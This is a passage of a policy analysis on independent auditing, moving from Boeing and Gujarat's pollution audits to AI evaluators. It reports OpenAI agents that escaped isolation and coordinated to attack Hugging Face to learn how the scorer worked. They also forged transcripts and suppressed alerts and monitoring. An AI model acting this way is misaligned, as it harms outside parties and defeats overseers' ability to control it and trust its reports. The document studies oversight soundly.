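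They did not end the pressure. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganized the management of its delegates but that they could still face retaliation. In September 2025, the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing, partly because an employee had pressed a delegate to approve a MAX after the delegate had found that it did not meet the standards. The delegate's objection at least reached the regulator, and Boeing now faced a penalty for the pressure, though a small one for a company of its size.

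The FAA has also used its power to limit production. In January 2024, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. The FAA capped Boeing's output of the aircraft at 38 a month until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. The cap cost Boeing sales every month, which gave the company a strong reason to fix its quality control.

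### How far the comparison holds for AI

Famous disasters are a biased sample. Flying is very safe, and most companies never have to correct their accounts, so AI regulators can learn from these cases how outside checks fail, but not how often. The cases may even make third-party assessment look worse than it is, because no one investigates the crashes that inspectors prevent.

Accountants and aviation engineers also have firm standards to check against. Accounting rules fill thousands of pages. Aviation rules require that a failure that would destroy an airliner be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. They can estimate such small probabilities because they know how often individual parts fail. No comparable failure rates exist for the ways a frontier model can misbehave. Adding a second copy of the model to watch the first would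 not help the way a second sensor does, because both copies have learned the same things and may make the same mistake.

A long record of failures makes it possible to improve the checks. Investigators recover a crashed aircraft's flight recorders and publish what they find, so every airline can learn from it. Companies must disclose corrections to their accounts, so researchers can count them. But even with that record, Coates and Srinivasan could not establish whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had done more good than harm. AI regulators will probably wait much longer for a clear answer about their rules.

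These differences are a reason not to copy the certificates used in finance and aviation, which depend on knowing what a good result looks like. They matter less for the remedies that followed the scandals. Andersen and Boeing failed because the people who saw the problem could not or did not report it to someone with the authority and the will to act, not because the science was immature. An AI company could already let its assessors report directly to independent directors, protect employees who speak to them, and make a named executive certify its safety claims. Independence may be harder to achieve. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an AI standards body modeled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, and the accountants' experience before 2002 is a reason to ask how much control the developers would have over it.

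The MAX was the 12th version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing mainly had to show that the changes were safe. MCAS looked like a small addition to an existing system, partly because Boeing described it that way. AI companies change their models far more often than Boeing changes the 737, so an auditor who relies on a developer's account of what is new could miss something important several times a year.

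## A randomized trial of who pays the auditor

Enron and the banks that issued mortgage bonds paid the firms that judged them, but nobody can test how those firms would have judged them if someone else had paid. Four economists were able to run a similar test on pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. They worked with the state's environmental regulator for two years to change how auditors got their work and their pay at about half of 473 factories (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

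### How factories bought clean reports

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to submit an outside audit every year, because the regulator's inspections were not enforcing pollution limits. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the regulator. Under the ordinary system, the factory chooses and pays the auditor.

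The court had included safeguards. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a factory that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common kind in the trial, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees (then about $800), but factories that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 on average, and a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

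The legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from a factory's boiler, was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 93% of factories were within the limit, and 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The clustering could have been real, since a factory has little reason to spend money on getting far below the limit, so the researchers sent other teams to repeat the measurements unannounced. Those teams found that 59% of the factories exceeded the limit and only 19% were just below it. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, probably because writing down an unremarkable number cost less than measuring. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

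### Four changes to the auditor's job

The researchers put 233 factories, chosen at random, under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept. It could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund, for which the researchers had raised the money, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit. This covered the cost of measuring and left a modest profit.
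- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

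Suppose a boiler emits 300 milligrams per cubic meter, twice the limit. Under the old system, an auditor could report 140 without taking a sample and expect the factory to hire him again the next year. In the second year of the trial, the factory could not offer the auditor future work, and repeated errors like this could cost him 17,500 rupees per audit, so the factory could still offer a bribe, but it would have to be larger.

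Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others to work. Auditors could pocket higher pay if nobody checked their work. Repeat measurements would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find clients, and random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. This is plausible, but the trial tested the four changes only together.

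### What happened to the reports and the pollution

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Audit readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings within the limit in the final pollution survey | 57% | 60% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors in the new system still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit, where repeat measurements found only 14%.

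Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. The new system therefore changed how firms reported, rather than just selecting more honest ones. There is also some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect by itself. Reported pollution fell during the first year at factories in the new system, then jumped when the bonus began, but did not jump at the other factories. However, every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have contributed.

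About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers surveyed pollution at both groups of factories. The average reading was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, almost entirely because of cleaner wastewater. At factories whose wastewater got no further treatment, a drop of that size in one common measure of organic waste would be about 43 milligrams per liter. The average there was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a factory could cut its pollution considerably and still be far over the limit. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

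A few extremely dirty factories in the control group account for part of the effect. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues have good reasons not to cap them, since those factories had long records of violations. Still, the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on the reports.

### Why the dirtiest factories cleaned up

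An honest report leads a factory to pollute less if the regulator may act on it and the likely penalty costs more than the repair. Gujarat's regulator did impose serious penalties. In the year before the trial, it cut off the utilities of about 10% of the factories.

The regulator kept these penalties mainly for the worst cases. When its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases. At more than 10 times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Suppose such a penalty costs a factory $20,000 and cleaning up costs $5,000. At a 70% risk, the expected penalty is $14,000, so the factory cleans up. At 10% it is only $2,000, so the factory keeps polluting even though the regulator now knows how much it pollutes.

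The reductions in pollution followed this pattern and came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The researchers did not vary the penalties, so their explanation is an inference, but it fits the data well. It also supports Bogen's argument that audit findings need consequences, because honest audits seem to have worked where the regulator was likely to punish and to have done little elsewhere.

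The same team ran another experiment alongside the audit trial, on the regulator's own inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe doubling the inspection rate at some factories, with the extra visits chosen at random. Compliance rose only slightly. In a 2014 draft, they reported that these factories were more than twice as likely to be cited for a violation, but that the regulator found no more of the extreme polluters. The program succeeded by the usual measures of regulatory activity, but it mostly turned up violations that the regulator did not punish severely.

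When the regulator could choose which factories to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues found that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times more than the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each factory polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

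Random choice therefore helped in the audit trial and wasted effort in the inspections. Picking the auditor by lottery stops the factory from choosing a friendly one, but a lottery works poorly for deciding where to look if someone already has a good idea of where the trouble is. An AI regulator could assign assessors by lottery and still let them concentrate on the most worrying models.

### How far the result carries over to AI

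Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market for third-party audits. In every such market they knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by bond issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. But they also found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat.

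AI companies have mostly chosen their own assessors so far, and the leading proposals for private certifiers would usually let companies choose and pay their certifiers too, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid for their own credit ratings. The Gujarat trial is good evidence that letting companies choose and pay their auditors can corrupt reports on a large scale, and that changing this arrangement can help.

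The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy. Two laboratories that measure dust in the same chimney use the same units and procedures, but AI assessors still lack common standards. If a second assessor got a different answer, the first might have been lenient, or the two might only have used different prompts.

Chance would also cause disagreements. If two honest assessors each made 100 attempts to get past the malware safeguard described earlier, with its true failure rate of 3%, their failure counts would differ by 4 or more about one time in seven. Pollution readings also vary by chance, but the researchers averaged each auditor's errors over nine pollutants and usually several factories, so much of the noise canceled out. An AI assessor who examines two or three models a year would not produce enough results for a fair accuracy bonus.

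Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman that offers a way around part of this problem. The person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could ask a developer to plant a known weakness in a copy of a model, then send in the assessor. This would not require agreement on how to measure every risk, but the developer would have to keep the weakness secret, and an assessor who found it might still miss the real ones.

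Only six companies signed the White House accord, too few for any experiment to detect an effect like the one in Gujarat. An assessor may also need months to learn how one developer works. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the auditor for longer than a year, which would save effort but give the auditor and the developer time to become friendly.

Random assignment would end an assessor's hope that a lenient report will bring an invitation to test the next model, but a developer could still offer the assessor a job. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who is offered four times his salary, plus shares, in the middle of an assessment. An AI company could make such an offer far more easily than a textile factory could, so random assignment would still need the waiting periods for job changes that Brundage and colleagues propose.

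AI companies also have more to lose from a leak. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that an evaluation body with early access to every leading developer's models would become a prime target for spies. A lottery might increase this risk, because every assessor in the pool would have to be ready to handle any company's secrets.

### The proposal for an AI evaluation clearinghouse

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that Congress create an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, a federal body that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from AI companies to fund their work, and assign auditors to companies. The federation argues that private auditors should do the testing under government supervision because recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to provide neutral technical oversight themselves.

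| | Gujarat trial | Proposed clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the auditor | The researchers, by lottery | The clearinghouse, as a neutral intermediary |
| Who pays | A central fund | Companies, through an opt-in fee |
| Check on the auditor's work | Repeat measurements | Accreditation and government oversight |
| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay in the second year | None in the four main recommendations |
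| Penalty for a bad result | Possible closure or loss of electricity | None in the four main recommendations |

The clearinghouse would adopt the two changes that most directly remove the company's power over its auditor. But accreditation only shows that an auditor is competent, and Gujarat's auditors were already certified when they made up readings. The clearinghouse could add a stronger check by having a second auditor repeat a sample of each auditor's tests, once standards make the results comparable.

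The opt-in fee is a more serious weakness because companies with something to hide could stay out, while careful companies would have the most to gain from joining. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about 30% of the factories in the trial submitted no report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, these included especially dirty factories. Congress could make the fee and the audit compulsory for the largest developers. It would also have to protect the clearinghouse from political pressure, because whoever controls the assignments could send lenient auditors to favored companies.

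The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping company money out altogether. Existing federally funded research centers would test models' hacking ability on classified benchmarks, at a cost of roughly $30–75 million in the first year. Their contracts restrict outside work, so AI companies could not pay them. The centers would be more independent than testers who collect a fee from developers, but testing would still be voluntary. The National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models the government should see before release, not to order repairs.

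AI Frontiers prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer loses its own money if it misjudges the risk. This resembles Gujarat's accuracy bonus, but nobody has to repeat the test to find out who was right. However, an insurer can't lose more money than it has, so it has little reason to care whether a disaster would cause damage worth twice its capital or a hundred times. Insurance therefore gives the weakest incentive for the largest risks.

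## METR's investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2024, METR warned against mistaking its own model tests for oversight. In August 2026, it published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to attack another company, and in October it published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk. Both companies cooperated voluntarily, and no law required either to act on METR's findings.

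### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, on tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and use one particular weakness in a target program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had broken in. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat, got around their isolation and began exchanging messages.

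From July 10 to 13, hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the flags, but expected the scorer to reject any obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had got its flag, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

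OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, eight days after agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and disclosed its role on July 21. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand what was happening. OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not using it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

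### Six days inside OpenAI

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at the company as embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access to non-public records. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

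The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, such as what the agents did, why, and whether they hid it. OpenAI also set the period under review, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the agents' messages in May and the days after July 13, when agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs, so they could describe the fault in detail but not judge whether the company was fixing it.

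OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the internal research model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too.

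The first visit lasted two days and covered about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When the investigators' drafts pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set. To test whether this set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good check against a company leaving out awkward transcripts, although OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

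METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

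They also admit that while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this worry affected some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their conclusions. Like Gujarat's auditors under the old system, METR depended on the company it was examining, though for future access rather than fees. Some readers on LessWrong, an online forum, thought this dependence and the redactions made "independent" misleading in the title *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One wanted companies to accept investigations like those of the US agency that examines air crashes, and to be legally required to if necessary.

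### Using AI to read the records

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Even at one million tokens each, reading all 1,300 would take a person more than seven years without a break. The investigators therefore used AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts and pick out passages for them to check. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

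The analysis was often unreliable. One agent missed much of the data behind a draft graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first analysis might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the plan.

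Sol had itself taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the activity. Wijk and colleagues found no case of it lying in its analysis but were not confident they would have noticed. Repeating part of the work with another company's model would have been a useful check.

### The main findings

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined quickly. In their written reasoning, they recognized that the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the group learn to cheat. One agent assigned hundreds of jobs to others, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the rest.

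At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out better forgeries. This is a serious problem for auditors of AI agents, because transcripts are the main evidence of what the agents did. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

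The figures for messages and participants are fairly reliable because they come from a nearly complete set of records. The explanation of the agents' motives is less certain because it relies more on Sol's reading of their reasoning. But OpenAI's figures support the view that impossible tasks led to much of the cheating. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

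### What OpenAI changed, and why

OpenAI made substantial changes between July and November.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Suspended research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | The incident |
| Announced August 18 | Paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and decided to revise its safety rules | The incident and internal tests of a new model |
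| August 26 | Announced new alignment training and rules for responding to alerts | The incident; METR may have contributed |
| September 20 to October 1 | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A new containment failure |
| September 28 | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests and researchers' concerns |
| October 23 and November 18 | Described offline training and faster shutdown | The containment failures; legal pressure is possible |

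In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed the August pause to the incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its published safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Those rules already committed OpenAI to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The pause was therefore close to what the company had promised before METR arrived.

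eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the revision as a rewrite of the whole rulebook. On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. It argued that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

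METR's report could have influenced OpenAI's August pause even though it was published eight days after the pause was announced, because the investigators had already shown OpenAI earlier versions. OpenAI's announcement does not mention them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, released on the same day as METR's report, provides the best evidence of influence. It says that the outside assessment "informed its own analysis" but does not credit METR with any particular change.

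Some of the measures announced that day fit METR's findings well. OpenAI said it was training agents to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. Its staff must also pause the relevant activity after the most severe alerts unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But OpenAI's researchers had studied the same incident and also identified impossible tasks and unauthorized messages as causes, so they might have chosen the same remedies without METR.

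The September pause had a different trigger, a research model that had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI had also disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. The research model gained internet access about a month after OpenAI announced stricter isolation, which suggests that the August measures were incomplete or inadequate. METR might have warned of this if its agreement had let it examine the measures.

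Outside pressure was also growing. By September 11, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, linked this to warnings from former researchers, resignations and news of agents escaping their test environments. That pressure may have made a pause easier to justify, but the new failure is enough to explain its timing.

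OpenAI made the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. The Wall Street Journal, not OpenAI, broke the story the day before AI executives were due at the White House, so the timing is weak evidence that OpenAI was trying to impress the government. The July incident had shown how dangerous persistence could be, and may well have made OpenAI's testers less willing to accept it.

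On October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI described offline environments for training frontier models and said its strongest models were testing the barriers. On November 18, it described more controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before its release.

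In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model used about 20% as much computing power as running it, and said that its security work had greatly delayed frontier research. This makes it hard to dismiss the changes as public relations, even though nearly everything known about how well they work comes from OpenAI.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, two days before the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*. The lawsuit cannot have prompted offline training, which OpenAI had already described in October. But Bonta began investigating soon after the attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), so the company may have been preparing for legal trouble for months.

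Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, creating a "public nuisance" under state law, and misled people about safety. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from risky ones. He called the Hugging Face hack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

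OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said its response to the problem had included publishing "detailed technical and independent reports". METR's report is good evidence that OpenAI was open about the agents' behavior, but weak evidence that the company's safeguards were adequate, because the agreement had excluded that question.

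Bonta used OpenAI's disclosures against it, citing its October announcement that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Public disclosure can thus lead to enforcement even without a formal reporting channel, but that risk gives other companies a reason not to disclose. A legal duty to report such incidents would weaken that incentive, because failing to report would also carry a penalty.

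If Bonta wins, a court could make some of OpenAI's voluntary measures mandatory. The settlement did the same for Meta's advertising, but that took nearly four years.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page risk report from August 2026 covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains the first. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "low" as of July 15, up from "very low" in February. It also disclosed lapses, including one in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

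METR published its review of the misalignment section on October 20. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR wrote that the report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

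Because capabilities are rising quickly, it matters why a risk estimate is low. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, is inclined to, and gets past the company's monitoring. With invented probabilities of 1%, 20% and 50%, the risk is 0.1%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5%. A single new model can therefore make an estimate badly wrong if it depends on the model's inability to cause a catastrophe, while good evidence about inclination and monitoring might still hold.

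Anthropic showed METR examples that it left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reviewer with access to confidential material can therefore correct a misleading impression, but the public has to take METR's word for how serious the examples are.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to the October review or announced a change because of it, though it has responded to METR before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. During the review, Anthropic sent METR a revised version, and METR expected the public version to be similar. In May, METR (2026) expected similar revisions to the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Even so, in the updated version of its *Review of "Risks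 from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

These revisions show that METR can get Anthropic to change what it writes, but not that Anthropic changed how it trains or monitors its models, which would cost far more.

### Acting on a finding when no law requires it

Like the facial analysis audits, OpenAI's response is evidence against a strict reading of Bogen's claim about outside testers. The company stopped training, spent heavily on monitoring and held back a model before any court ordered it to. But most of these changes resulted from the incident itself, later failures or internal tests, and METR probably played only a modest part in them. Its investigation more clearly improved public knowledge, by providing a much fuller account of the agents' behavior than OpenAI's alone.

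OpenAI did have some legal duties, and it lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice among the requirements its safety practices must meet. But it had no legal duty to repair anything because of the seven questions or METR's answers, and nobody outside the company was responsible for checking the repairs.

Anthropic's case is a harder test because there was no break-in to embarrass the company. METR objected that the evidence was too weak, which Anthropic could remedy by producing better evidence or by slowing development until it has it. Either could delay a model, and customers have little reason to demand either when the reviewer agrees that the present risk is low. Under a duty like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, Anthropic would have had a month to adopt METR's recommendations or justify refusing them, and its response would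 now be public.

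## Outside assessors inside AI companies and the White House accord

METR's investigators spent six days inside OpenAI at the company's invitation after a serious incident. In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI developers promised a more lasting arrangement, in which outside evaluators would work in the companies' offices and examine models long before release. By early December, OpenAI had signed up four organizations, one of which was publicly complaining about how little OpenAI would let it examine.

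### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge on September 12. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and several former colleagues had echoed him. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), Amodei said that Anthropic would bring in an outside evaluation team even if its rivals did not. The evaluators would get desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings without edits by Anthropic and report what access it had refused.

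Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed the plan within hours. Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, and critics have since pressed him to keep that promise.

The companies had a selfish reason to make these promises. Ough points out that the plan might help them avoid legislation, and recalls that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. But there is a good technical case for letting evaluators in. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, sets it out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI had not released, so a test of the finished product would have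 come too late. Many risks also depend on how a company runs its models, such as whether its monitoring covers all of them. Models may also notice they are being tested and behave differently.

### What the evaluators asked for

On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Bogen signed it in a personal capacity, as did Joy Buolamwini, who led the first facial analysis audit, and Miles Brundage. They set five conditions:

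1. No AI company owns or governs the evaluator, does other significant business with it, or pays it according to what it finds. The evaluator controls its own text.
2. Each company embeds several organizations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can go straight to the company's board. The company can ask for redactions only for a limited time and only for a few reasons, such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
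4. The company does not retaliate over an unflattering result, and the evaluator's funding survives one.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The first and fourth conditions address auditors' dependence on the company they are judging, the problem that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits. A direct line to the board was missing when Andersen had doubts about Enron. But none of the five conditions covers what a company must do when an evaluator finds a fault. Bogen had called for mandatory fixes three days earlier, so she presumably saw the letter as covering part of the problem. The signatories also describe the list as incomplete.

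OpenAI published its own list on September 22, with four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for how to do it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes the finding. This is sensible when the problem is a security hole that attackers could exploit, but the coming publicity is OpenAI's only incentive to fix it.

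### The accord and its deadlines

President Trump hosted the companies at the White House on September 29 and published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super Intelligence" is his preferred term for AI. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, the six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had spoken in favor of embedding evaluators.

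Each signatory agreed to put technical safety controls on its models, set up an internal team to monitor risks, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator to check whether the controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings and the company's response.

All of this is voluntary. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that the signatories called the accord "morally binding" and left open the possibility that Congress would write it into law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering binding rules of its own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, critically summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

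The accord had no dates. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. The White House published them on December 3. Stan lists five:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
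| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to get an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance |

The dates are in an awkward order. An auditor hired in December is supposed to check the company's controls, but the company doesn't need minimum standards for them until a month later, and it writes those standards itself. The board committee could then meet in January with no audit to discuss, and even that meeting is only an aim. There is no deadline for finishing the audit, publishing the results or correcting faults, so all six companies could meet every date before an auditor had examined anything.

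Still, the public knows which companies promised to hire an auditor and by when, unlike in New York. Journalists can therefore ask each company in January who its auditor is.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI may have met that deadline early. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in his AI newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the program as a way of honoring the accord.

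| Assessor | What it examines | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Copies of the model from different stages of the run, with transcripts and monitoring records |
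| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model as it trains | Model internals, analyzed with Goodfire's own software |

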